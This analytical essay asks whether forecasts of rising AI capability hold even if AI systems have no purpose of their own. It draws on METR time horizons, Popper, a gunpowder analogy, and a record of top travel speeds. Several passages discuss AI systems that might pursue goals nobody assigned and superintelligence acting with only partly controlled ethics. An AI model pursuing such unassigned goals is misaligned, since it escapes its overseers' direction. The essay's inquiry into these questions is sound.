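# Whether capability trends can be extrapolated without assuming agent purpose

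## The argument from trends and the objection from intent

Trend extrapolation means forecasting a quantity by assuming that its past pattern of change will continue. Demographers apply it to birth rates, engineers to computer chips, and artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters to the abilities of machines. These forecasters argue that AI systems have become steadily more capable for years, so they will at some point reach a level that matters a great deal, perhaps because they can do most human work or cause great damage. They often support this argument by comparing AI to an older technology, such as vehicles that became faster or explosives that became stronger.

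Critics object that nothing reaches a goal unless someone intends it, and that AI systems intend nothing. If this objection is sound, it defeats every forecast based on capability trends, however good the data. The question of intent came up in a 2021 exchange that compared AI with gunpowder.

Judging the objection from intent requires distinguishing a system's capability from its propensity. *Capability* is what a system can do when someone gives it a task, whether or not it would do it unasked. *Propensity* is what a system tends to do when it has a choice. Trend arguments start from capability, while claims about intent are mostly about propensity or about people.

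### The four steps

The trend argument has four steps:

1. A measure has risen.
2. It will keep rising.
3. A certain level of it matters.
4. Reaching that level leads to harm, or to benefit.

In the May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander draws the bare argument from trends as a rising line with a level marked "High" some way above its present end. The picture covers the first two steps of the argument, which needs another source for what "High" means and what happens at that level.

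The first step, measurement, is harder than it looks. One much-used measure of AI is the *time horizon*, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, developed the measure, and its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lists the weak points. Only about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, so the results depend heavily on which kinds of task happen to be common at a given length. The resulting uncertainty is often a factor of two in either direction. For recent models, a different but reasonable choice of curve would lower the 50% figure by up to 35%. This uncertainty is large for a claim about one model but matters much less for a claim about a trend. If the horizon doubles every seven months, as METR first estimated,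 an error of a factor of two moves the date of any milestone by seven months.

Step two needs evidence about the future, and past data points provide surprisingly little. The usual alternative to endless growth is an *S-curve*, or sigmoid, which starts slowly, speeds up, then flattens at a limit. Its standard formula is σ(x) = eˣ / (1 + eˣ). When x is far below zero, the denominator is almost exactly 1, so the early part of the curve is almost exactly the exponential eˣ. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's data and put its midpoint, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025, a date already past when they published. Their curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential did (a mean squared error of 27 against 340), but they concede that the comparison is unfair because they fitted the horizon itself, while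 METR fitted its logarithm.

Step three requires a reason to think that the number on the vertical axis corresponds to anything in the world. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a two-hour time horizon does not mean a model can do any two-hour job. Its tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The two hours are also how long a task would take a newcomer, such as a freelance contractor, not someone who already knows the project. A forecaster can therefore predict the curve exactly and still be wrong about what models will be able to do.

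Step four is about consequences, and it needs evidence about behaviour, which the graph does not provide. Whether a very capable system does harm depends on who uses it, what they ask it to do, what it does without being asked, and what could prevent the harm.

Uncertainty about the steps also compounds. Someone who gives each step an 80% chance, given the ones before it, ends up at about 41% for the whole argument. This is one reason two people can accept the same graph and still disagree widely about what it implies.

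### Whose purpose?

The phrase "someone must intend it" does not specify who. A company that builds driverless cars wants to sell them, or to sell more of them than a rival does. This is the *makers' purpose*, which is what the people who build, fund or buy a technology are trying to achieve. A passenger who types in the address of the airport gives the car an *assigned goal*, a task that a user or operator gives to a system. The car then steers, brakes and reroutes around a closed road until it reaches the airport, and it does the same for whatever address the next passenger types in.

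Now suppose the car kept ending up at the seaside, whoever sat in it and whatever destination they typed. It took the coast road even when the motorway was faster, and when the coast road was closed it found another way to the beach. Most people would start to say the car had a goal of its own. A *system's own goal* is an outcome that the system pursues across situations without anyone telling it to.

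The purpose of a system's makers, the purpose of its user and any goal of its own can easily exist separately. An ordinary car has makers with a purpose and a driver with a destination, but it can kill someone without having any goal of its own.

### Two objections in one

The objection from intent has two forms, and people often slide from one to the other in the middle of a conversation.

The first form of the objection is that vehicles, explosives or computers may improve for a while, but they will not reach a remote and impressive level unless somebody wants that level and works towards it. Someone who raises this objection accepts that the measure has risen but denies step two, that the rise will continue as far as the forecast needs.

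Some end points are reached only if someone aims at them. Nobody finishes a cathedral by accident, for example. But a city can pass a million inhabitants without any of the people who moved there having wanted that, because each came for their own reasons, such as a job or a room with a relative. The difference seems to be that a cathedral is a particular design whose parts must fit together, while a bigger city is only more of something people already want in small amounts. An AI forecaster will say that greater capability is like the growth of a city. A critic can answer that some of the levels people fear or hope for are closer to cathedrals. Even so, the required purpose may be present, since some AI developers do aim at a distant level. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says it will try to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as systems that outperform humans at most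 economically valuable work.

The second form of the objection is that a system that wants nothing will not do anything dangerous. People who raise it accept the whole capability curve, and even the claim that the level matters, but dispute step four. Security analysts similarly define threat as capability times intent, which makes the threat zero when intent is zero.

Stated without qualification, the objection from intent would imply that guns are harmless, because a gun wants nothing. A person who uses an AI system can supply the intent, and accidents require none. The objection can only rule out harm that a system causes in pursuit of its own goals, without any user asking for it. That would still be an important result, because many warnings about AI concern this kind of harm. The objection therefore depends on what it means for a system to "want" something.

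### What "goal" can mean

The weakest useful definition of purpose comes from *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943), which considers only how an object and its surroundings affect each other and ignores the object's internal workings. On this definition, behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to some other object or event.

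In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow knew their definition of purposeful behavior was vague, and they used machines to sharpen it. People design a clock for a purpose, but its movement doesn't work towards any final condition. People use a gun for a purpose, but it fires just as well at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is itself purposeful, because reaching the target is part of how it operates.

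The torpedo differs because it uses negative feedback. It registers the gap between its position and the goal's, and adjusts its next movement to shrink that gap. A thermostat with its heater, a homing missile and an amoeba following a chemical source all meet this test. The three men then separated out behaviour that involves prediction, as when a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be rather than to where it is. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to work by Wiener and Bigelow on this problem, for a device that would extrapolate an enemy aircraft's path for the time a shell took to arrive. Feedback can also fail. A machine that corrects too hard overshoots, corrects harder the other way, and swings in widening arcs until it misses the goal, much as a patient with damage to the cerebellum spills a glass of water on the way to the mouth.

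This definition is attractive because anyone can test whether an object meets it by moving the target or blocking the path and seeing whether the object compensates. But it is too broad, since it includes thermostats, which few people have in mind when they worry about what AI systems want.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the *intentional stance*, in which we treat a system as having beliefs and desires, work out what it ought to do given them, and predict that it will do it. His standard example was a chess computer. Nobody can predict its moves from the physics of its circuits, and hardly anybody can from its program, but a player who assumes that it wants to win and can see the board can predict them fairly well. On Dennett's view, a system whose behaviour is reliably and richly predictable in this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters, and there is no further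 fact to look for inside it. Critics think this view attributes beliefs and desires too freely. Even a thermostat qualifies in a trivial way, though the stance doesn't improve our predictions there, because "it closes the switch below 19 degrees" predicts just as much as "it wants the room warm".

Conscious intention is at the far end, and it means having an aim and knowing that one has it. This is what most people mean by purpose in daily life. Rosenblueth and colleagues started from this sense, taking the idea of purpose from our awareness of voluntary action. They remarked that a person who lifts a glass chooses to drink, not which muscles to contract, but they then defined purpose without reference to awareness.

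The second form of the objection has a problem under either sense of "wants nothing." If the phrase means "has no conscious intention," the premise may well be true of AI systems, but it does not follow that they are safe. A homing torpedo has no conscious intention either, and nobody would call it safe. If the phrase is meant in the behavioural sense, the conclusion is more plausible, but the premise is false as soon as an AI agent works around obstacles to finish a task a user gave it. A narrower version of the objection survives, which is that AI systems have no goals of their own and pursue only those that somebody assigned them. This is a claim about how trained systems behave, not about consciousness, and only observing such systems can settle it.

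### Laws, trends and the need for a causal story

The first form of the objection resembles a more respectable one in the philosophy of science that does not mention intent. Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that prophets of history confuse trends with laws. A law is a universal statement that a certain result follows whenever certain conditions hold, while a trend describes only what happened over a particular period, such as a rise in some quantity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, a trend may reverse when the conditions behind it change, so it cannot by itself support a prediction and itself needs explaining.

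Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* includes Popper's example of Marx's trend towards the accumulation of means of production. Popper points out that we should not expect this trend to persist in a population that is shrinking fast, and that a population may shrink for reasons unrelated to economics. Using a trend honestly therefore means looking for conditions under which it would disappear. Popper thought historicists could not do this because they could not imagine their favourite trend ending, which he called "a poverty of imagination". Eclipses can be predicted centuries ahead only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, and societies are neither. Popper did not deny that trends exist or that they are useful to know about. In a 1980 reply, the philosopher Hudelson argued that Popper never showed laws of social development to be impossible.

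Masrani (2021), in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, used this argument against AI forecasting. He argued that climate projections rest on physical laws, while AI forecasts rest on trends, which eventually stop. He accepted that people may extrapolate, but not arbitrarily far. He also called "we will have AGI in the next 50 years" a completely nonsensical prediction, a judgment that looks less plausible now than it did in 2021. The essay includes a good reply from the researcher Max Daniel, who points out that a forecaster can say what follows if a trend continues. This is a conditional prediction, the kind Popper approved of, but the forecaster still has to argue that the trend will continue.

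Even Alexander, who defends extrapolation, thinks that argument should rest on a causal account of what drives the trend and why the driver will last, where one exists. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads, how often patients recover and how many people can still catch it will forecast an epidemic far better than someone who only extends the trend line. But understanding is nearly always partial, and forecasts based on partial understanding can go wrong. In one of Alexander's examples, United Nations forecasters repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates in some countries were about to level off, but the rates kept falling. The forecasters were right that no birth rate can fall for ever, but that didn't tell them when the decline would stop.

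The plateau forecast by Ge and colleagues is more instructive because they had a mechanism. They modelled capability as a product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for "reasoning", a later technique that trains models to work through a problem in steps before answering. They proved that a product of S-curves with staggered midpoints grows exponentially at first, then at a falling percentage rate as each curve levels off, and goes flat after the last one does. They fitted the model to METR's data and estimated the midpoints as November 2024 for basic models and June 2026 for reasoning. A plateau would follow unless there was another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning.

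New models from OpenAI and Anthropic came out on the day the paper appeared, and their results counted against its simple S-curve with a midpoint in 2025. They could not distinguish its two-part model from METR's exponential, because the two stay close until about July 2026. *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the new models debunked the paper "in real time". A deeper difficulty is that the paper's forecast of a plateau assumes nobody will discover anything comparable to reasoning. Popper separately argued that no society can scientifically predict its own future knowledge. If he was right, we cannot scientifically predict either an end to breakthroughs or another one next year.

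Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that most had predicted slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among the furthest behind. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. He explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often predicted a pace between the old and new ones. Even a forecaster willing to assume that the trend would continue therefore had to choose between two trends.

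Forecasters have done better over shorter spans. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, close to the actual result of 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated the result on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 percentage points. Neither tally separates forecasters who reasoned about causes from those who extended a trend line. Together they make it hard to believe that expert reasoning about bottlenecks reliably predicts better than extrapolation, but they are far from showing that extrapolation reliably predicts better.

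Astral Codex Ten proposes that a forecaster who claims no understanding of a trend should use Lindy's law and expect the trend to last about as long again as it already has. In the law's simplest mathematical form, a trend of age *t* has a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) of surviving another *s* years. If the current era of AI began in 2019, then in 2026 it had even odds of lasting seven more years and a 2/9 (22%) chance of ending within two. The rule is crude, since its answer depends on the choice of starting date, and a forecaster who applies it every year will still be predicting a long future in the year the trend ends. Its main use is to shift the burden of proof to critics who say the curve is about to bend, since they need a reason to expect the bend soon.

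There is also no trend to extrapolate for tasks that AI cannot yet do at all. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that other kinds of reasoning do much better for these tasks, while extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence.

Popper therefore demands less than a full causal explanation. A forecaster needs only to list the conditions that sustain the trend and judge how long they will last. For AI, these include money, chips, data centres, and researchers who keep finding new methods. Several of these conditions depend on what the makers want, but none requires the machines to want anything, so step two can hold for a system with no goals of its own.

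## The gunpowder engineer: a warning about city-destroying weapons in the year 1400

Gunpowder weapons improved for centuries without having any purpose of their own, so they are a fair first case for trend extrapolation. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, brought them into the AI debate in 2021. That July, the economist Daron Acemoglu had argued in *The Washington Post* that AI was already displacing workers and helping governments watch their citizens, and that people should attend to these harms and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Alexander replied in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that harm today is no evidence against worse harm later, just as wildfires today do not rule out famines in 2100. He wrote that most new technologies make wrongdoers more efficient, but that superintelligent AI would be "an entirely new class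 of actor", whose ethics people would only partly control.

Many readers disagreed, and he replied to them in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*.

### The submarine and its crew

Eugene Norman wrote that narrow AI would never lead to superintelligence, because "There's no becoming self aware in the algorithms." Alexander replied that he had no idea what self-awareness was, but doubted that it was an extra piece of code. Computers without it could already beat people at chess, Go and StarCraft, and he expected them to do whatever else people thought required it. He cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim. Alexander added that even if an engineer proved that nothing in the engine or the reactor swims, the submarine could still launch a nuclear missile at him.

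Chris Thomas raised a different objection. He compared algorithms to the street punks Batman beats up, who work for somebody else. He agreed that algorithms can do great harm because there are humans behind them, but said they lack the parts for general superintelligence.

The submarine analogy is a good answer to Norman but doesn't answer Thomas well, because a submarine has a crew that launches the missile. Thomas could accept the analogy and say that AI is dangerous in the same way, as a machine that carries out somebody's orders. Alexander's actual reply to Thomas was about how general AI systems can be. A formula that scores prisoners for parole will never play chess, but AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go by playing against itself, learned chess and the Japanese game shogi by the same method. Alexander expected learning systems to master wider and wider sets of tasks. That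 deals with the missing parts, but a very general system might still act only when somebody tells it to.

In the original thread on Astral Codex Ten, another reader came closer to answering Thomas by doubting that anyone at Facebook had intended users' feeds to look the way they do, or that the people who wrote trading algorithms had wanted small blips to cause sudden market falls. Those programs were acting for somebody and still did things nobody had asked for.

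Alexander conceded to the sceptics that human motivation and attention confused him, and that he did not know whether AI systems had an equivalent. He thought they might acquire one simply by training on tasks that need it. But of everything on the path to human-level AI, he thought this was the most likely to need a breakthrough instead of steady progress.

Evidence from AI agents, which work through long tasks in many steps, has since settled part of this. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave AI models research problems, with up to 120 hours for each attempt and 40 hours of computing on one AI chip. GPT-5 was still improving its solution after 30 chip hours in only 21% of its attempts, compared with 43% for the newer Fable 5.1. Older models often found one workable solution and then only adjusted its settings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's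 agents can now do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, although people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

Much of the attention problem has therefore gone. Whether that took a breakthrough depends on whether the "reasoning" training of recent years counts as one. Motivation is harder to judge from these results. They are good evidence that a system can stick to an assigned goal for days, but because a person set every task, they provide almost no evidence about whether it has goals of its own.

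### From the cannon to Hiroshima

In a story by a commenter called Dionysus, a military engineer in Constantinople in 1400 sees that gunpowder weapons have become more powerful, reliable and portable over the past two centuries. He warns the citizens that such weapons will soon be able to blow up a whole city and may end civilisation, and he calls for a Gunpowder Safety Committee. Dionysus granted that the engineer was right about the danger, since nuclear weapons exist, but argued that he could not have known when it would come or what form it would take. His committee could have done nothing useful, because nobody had discovered uranium or knew what an isotope was. A more sensible colleague tells the engineer to think about Ottoman cannons, which might soon break down the city's walls, as they did in 1453.

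A generous estimate of the charge for the largest fifteenth-century cannon is 150 kg of gunpowder. Gunpowder is about half as powerful as TNT by weight, so this charge equals about 75 kg of TNT, or 0.3 billion joules. The Hiroshima bomb released roughly 200,000 times as much energy, about 63 trillion joules, or the equivalent of 15,000 tonnes of TNT. Matching it would have required setting off roughly 30,000 tonnes of gunpowder in one place.

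An engineer could have fitted a curve to gunpowder in at least two ways. Suppose that in 1453 he looked at the largest charge anyone had fired, and that it had grown a thousandfold since the 1330s, from 150 grams to 150 kg. That is ten doublings in about 120 years. Matching the Hiroshima bomb would take a charge 200,000 times larger still, or between 17 and 18 more doublings, so at the same pace a single shot would reach that size in the 1660s.

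Now suppose he looked at power per kilogram. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* extends an exponential from gunpowder to the best explosive of 1942. Gunpowder had half the power of TNT, and Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that by 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. Power per kilogram had therefore risen less than fourfold in more than eleven centuries, or about one doubling every 600 years. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as effective as TNT. At the old pace that jump would have taken about 7,000 years, so this curve puts the atomic bomb shortly before the year 9000.

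One curve is almost three centuries early and the other about seven thousand years late. More data on gunpowder would not have helped, because gunpowder releases energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while fission splits their nuclei, which hold vastly more. AI Impacts attributes the jump more to this difference than to the nuclear chain reaction. The date also depended on somebody's purpose, since the United States spent about $26 billion, in 2014 dollars, on a project to build the bomb during a war. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* says that even physicists did not generally think nuclear weapons possible a few years before the first ones were built.

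Measured by explosive energy per dollar instead, there was hardly a jump. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while early atomic bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, excluding development. The comparison is rough because the TNT price covers only the explosive, while the bomb price covers the whole weapon. Still, a forecaster who tracked energy per dollar might have been about right on that measure for the 1940s without foreseeing that one aircraft could destroy a city.

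Another commenter made a similar point with a tower. A Stone Age man piles up some rocks, imagines the Burj Dubai (now the Burj Khalifa), and thinks he only needs more rocks, but rock has the wrong material properties for such a slender tower. His descendants will need steel and a theory of mechanics, and the chemistry of iron ore seems to have nothing to do with tall towers. The same point appears in an older joke about a monkey that climbs a tree to get nearer the moon.

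### Three tests for an analogy

The two stories suggest three questions to ask of any comparison between AI and an older technology. Does the same quantity rise from the present level to the level in question? Can the same mechanism raise it that far? Would a warning let anyone do something useful?

The gunpowder and rock tower warnings both tracked the right quantity, since energy is the same quantity whether it comes from powder or uranium, and height is the same quantity however it is reached. The warnings were useless because they had the wrong mechanism.

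Capability is harder to measure for AI. When a reader asked for evidence that human-level AI was possible within about 50 years, Alexander pointed to attempts to estimate how capable computers were at various dates and extend the trend to human level. He admitted that this requires defining "capable", which is hard. Norman was right that no such trend line measures self-awareness, but this matters only if the level of AI people worry about requires it. Doing most human jobs, for example, may not.

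Alexander thought in 2021 that the path to human-level AI was "pretty straight", because human brains look much like bigger rat brains, and because programs that wrote essays, composed music and made pictures had all come from one kind of learning system trained on different data. One reader on Astral Codex Ten thought the whole dispute depended on whether existing methods would reach a limit, as gunpowder did, which Dionysus had assumed, or would scale, as Alexander assumed. This reader leaned towards Dionysus. Another guessed that human-level AI was centuries away, partly because the text and images that AI produced in 2021 were clearly worse than mediocre human work.

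The guess of centuries now looks badly wrong. In January 2026 the political scientist Andy Hall had AI collect data, run the analyses and write up an academic paper, and he thought the result was a very big deal. By November, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) said the same task "now feels almost trivial". The general method of training large neural networks on a great deal of data has lasted, with reasoning training added, so the mechanism has held up better for AI than it would have for gunpowder.

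It hasn't passed outright, though. Chemical explosives have a ceiling, set by the energy of chemical bonds, and nobody has found one for learning systems. But the engineer of 1400 didn't know about his ceiling either, so failing to find a limit is weak evidence that none exists. Unlike him, AI forecasters have a working example of the level in question. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible, but they don't show that current methods lead to it or whether levels far above it are possible.

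AI differs most from gunpowder in what people can do with a warning. In the thread, a comment on the rock tower imagined a Stone Age man worrying about "High Rise Building Risk". He might be right, but he could do nothing about it, and the commenter thought that people worried about general AI were in the same position. A reader pointed out that many interlocking bodies now oversee the safety of explosives, but these were created in response to tragedies, and their founders could examine what had exploded.

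Alexander's best reply was about the Y2K bug. Programmers in 1970 could not have predicted the computers of 2000, but they could have predicted that storing only two digits of the year would cause trouble, and acting on that could have saved a great deal of work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which is sceptical about superintelligence, comes close to this view when it grants that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have done well to think about an industrial world and how to prepare for it.

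The comparison with the engineer is weaker still in 2026, because researchers can experiment on the systems that worry them and companies can stop training them, whereas the engineer had no uranium to restrict. In July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Such steps may be too small. Further restrictions in August cut the computing power that OpenAI gave to its Astra models by 59%, but its other models took up about 85% of what was freed.

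### Does the choice of analogy settle the answer?

Alexander called himself "Patient Zero" for overworked metaphors, but he also objected to other people's. He wrote that our conclusion about whether to worry about AI depends on whether we compare it to cases where worry would have been right or cases where it would have been a mistake. He used Dionysus's story as an example. A Byzantine who feared that fireworks would keep him awake should have been thinking about Ottoman cannons instead. The people who worry about superintelligence are right if today's AI harms are the fireworks and superintelligence is the cannons, but wrong if today's harms are the cannons and superintelligence is the atomic bomb.

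He is right that we can't tell from the history of gunpowder which version to pick. Hindsight makes this worse, because Dionysus knew about Hiroshima and could invent an engineer whose alarm came true. Someone in 1400 could just as well have extrapolated the catapult and been wrong, but people don't tell stories about forecasts that failed.

The complaint goes too far if it means such stories are worthless. Dionysus wanted to show that a forecaster can be right about a danger and still be no help, and one example is enough for that. The choice between cannons and atomic bombs also isn't arbitrary once somebody says what it depends on. People in 1400 already had the mechanism used in the cannons of 1453, and the city could have rebuilt its walls against them, but nobody knew the mechanism of the atomic bomb, so nobody could have prepared for it. Evidence about AI can help show which of these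 superintelligence resembles.

### Gunpowder that invents fission

One reader thought the analogy left out an important difference. "A big pile of gunpowder isn't going to invent fission bombs", the reader wrote, but a good enough neural network might invent a better one. If so, the mechanism test changes, because a technology that has reached the limit of one method might help to find the next.

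The contrast is less sharp than it sounds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) observes that almost any technology contributes to its own improvement in some way. Gunpowder did too, since miners used it to blast out ore for the metal that gunmakers needed. The important difference is how much of the work of invention the technology does.

For AI, that share has become large. In August 2026, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, with help from one of two AI models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. OpenAI warns that research as a whole will probably speed up less than one might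 expect from such figures, because the tasks agents can't do become the bottleneck.

TasteVal measures something closer to invention. In each of its eight tasks, the AI under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to do the same job with the same coding AI, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. The leading model, Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score, though the uncertainty range is wide (1.15 to 4.37 times). Among leading models, this efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

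Yet the final scores from the same attempts, measured relative to the experts, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. So AI research ability began growing much faster at the end of 2025 by one reasonable measure, but kept growing at the same rate by another. A forecaster who wants to extrapolate has to choose between the two measures, much like the engineer with his two curves.

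Jaffe and Sherburn also checked whether the models were inventing anything. They used an AI to sort 540 of the models' final submissions by novelty, and none contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The better submissions mostly combined known methods. In the gunpowder analogy, the models made better powder but showed no sign of discovering fission. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% modified one. A contest with a clear score and 40 hours of computing may be a poor place to look for new ideas.

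Choosing what to work on seems harder for AI, and TasteVal doesn't test it. Hall and Myers found that the newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Researchers don't always agree on such choices. Anthropic built a test from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, labelled with experienced researchers' preferences, and estimates that human researchers agree with those labels 77% of the time. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. The makers therefore still direct the work toward their own purpose, even where agents do most of it.

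Whether AI's help with AI research makes progress speed up by itself depends on a threshold. Cunningham and colleagues express it with elasticities, each of which is the percentage change in one thing caused by a 1% change in another. In their basic model, progress in AI algorithms accelerates without any extra people or computing power if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1

Here *a* is the effect of existing algorithms on the pace of finding new ones. It is usually well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. The other two terms describe the feedback loop through AI itself: *b* is how much AI capability rises when algorithms improve, and *c* is how much the search for algorithms speeds up when capability rises.

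Grace explains that AI writers who mention nuclear weapons often have this kind of threshold in mind. They mean how quickly a single nuclear pile goes from almost inert to extremely reactive, not the jump in explosive power between 1940 and 1945.

Current estimates put AI below its threshold for self-sustaining progress. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that to reach it, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. The figure has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising. Their estimate leaves out improvements in choosing experiments, which TasteVal measures. When Jaffe and Sherburn added these improvements and assumed that AI directed all the research, they found that progress would be self-sustaining across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider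 plausible. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, progress would be self-sustaining only in the upper half of that range.

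## Vehicle speed: a curve that passed the moon landing and then went flat

Chemical explosives relied on one mechanism, which had a limit. Transport has changed mechanism repeatedly, from horses to trains, aircraft and rockets, and for more than a century each new machine came in time to keep the top speed rising. In 1961 a rocket engineer concluded from this history that people would be travelling at almost infinite speed within 21 years.

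### Infinite speed by 1982

The engineer G. Harry Stine had worked at the White Sands missile range in New Mexico and also wrote science fiction. Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, dates his essay "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative" to May 1961. In the part later reprinted as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, Stine plotted the top speed of human travel against the date. By his figures, people ran at 16 km/h in 30,000 BC and rode horses at 48 km/h by 2000 BC. Trains went from 16 km/h in 1830 to 206 km/h in 1905, and aircraft from 48 km/h in 1903 to twice the speed of sound in 1952. He expected someone to reach orbital speed in 1961, as the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin did that April. After that, he wrote, the curve gave "near-infinite speeds by 1982". He had no idea how this would happen, but he inferred from the curve that a major breakthrough must be coming.

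An ordinary exponential can't produce a date like that, because it doubles at equal intervals and so is still finite at every date. Plotted with a logarithmic scale for speed, it is a straight line. Stine's curve bent upwards even on that scale, meaning each doubling took less time than the one before. If doubling times shrink fast enough, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date.

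The simplest curve of this kind is a hyperbola. Stine gave no formula, so this one only illustrates his reasoning:

speed = C / (1982 − year)

Orbital speed is about 28,000 km/h. If the curve has that value in 1961, when 21 years remain, then C = 28,000 × 21 = 588,000. The speed doubles each time half the remaining years have passed. The first doubling takes ten and a half years, the next five and a quarter, the one after that just over two and a half, and all the doublings together take 21 years. The table compares this curve with an exponential that starts at the same speed and growth rate, just under 5% a year.

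| Year | Hyperbola (km/h) | Exponential (km/h) | Human record (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 28,000 | 28,000 | about 28,000 |
| 1969 | 45,000 | 41,000 | about 39,900 |
| 1975 | 84,000 | 55,000 | about 39,900 |
| 1981 | 588,000 | 73,000 | about 39,900 |

Both curves fit 1969 fairly well. By 1981, the exponential gives nearly twice the actual speed and the hyperbola almost fifteen times. The hyperbola also passes the speed of light less than five hours before it reaches infinity. It fits the past poorly too, giving 7,400 km/h for the year of the Wright brothers' first flight. Stine's own curve must therefore have been much steeper.

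Nothing with mass can reach the speed of light, and getting close takes enormous energy. Broderick (1997), in *STINE*, points out that a 100-ton ship at 99.99% of light speed would carry as much energy as well over a hundred million megatons of TNT. Stine's answer was that energy use was rising too, and that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces. He had similar curves for population and for life expectancy, which he projected would become unlimited for anyone born after 2000. He told writers never to extend one trend while holding everything else still. That is good advice, but he used each rising curve to dismiss the limits on the others. When Broderick (1996) asked him about the forecasts, he replied only that science fiction was still too conservative.

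In 1961 the method had a better record than its rivals, even though the forecast looks foolish now. According to Stine, officers at the US Air Force's research office drew the speed curve in 1953 and concluded that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957 and escape velocity, the speed needed to leave Earth for good, soon after. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and its Luna 1 probe escaped Earth's gravity in January 1959. Stine told this story after the event, so it calls for some caution. Still, other published forecasts gave dates that were far too late. Science-fiction writers who extended a plain exponential expected space flight around 1975. Shortly after Sputnik, the planetarium director I. M. Levitt expected a crewed trip to the moon in about 2000, and a panel of experts in *Look* magazine expected it in the 1990s.

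A *backtest* checks a forecasting method by applying it to past data and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Anyone who ran one in 1961 would have picked the steepest curve available, which soon began to give the worst forecasts.

Sceptics can also be unlucky with their timing. Stine thought computers might match the brain's number of circuits by 1970. In December 1996, Sullivan went through Stine's failed predictions and remarked that the world chess champion was still a human. Five months later, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov.

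### The record since 1969

In May 1969, on the way home from a rehearsal for July's moon landing, the three astronauts of Apollo 10 flew faster than anyone has since. Guinness World Records' *Fastest speed achieved by humans* puts their top speed at 39,937.7 km/h, while Ars Technica's *The fastest humans in the galaxy just got a spiffy patch* (2026) gives the more familiar 39,897 km/h.

In April 2026, NASA's Artemis II carried four people around the moon, the first to make the trip since 1972. NDTV's *We Came In Fast And Hot* reports that officials gave its top speed as 39,692 km/h, about 200 km/h short of the record. The story's headline gives 48,021 km/h, but that figure comes from a Mach number. Mach numbers compare a vehicle's speed with the speed of sound, which changes with air temperature, so they convert poorly to km/h at the edge of space.

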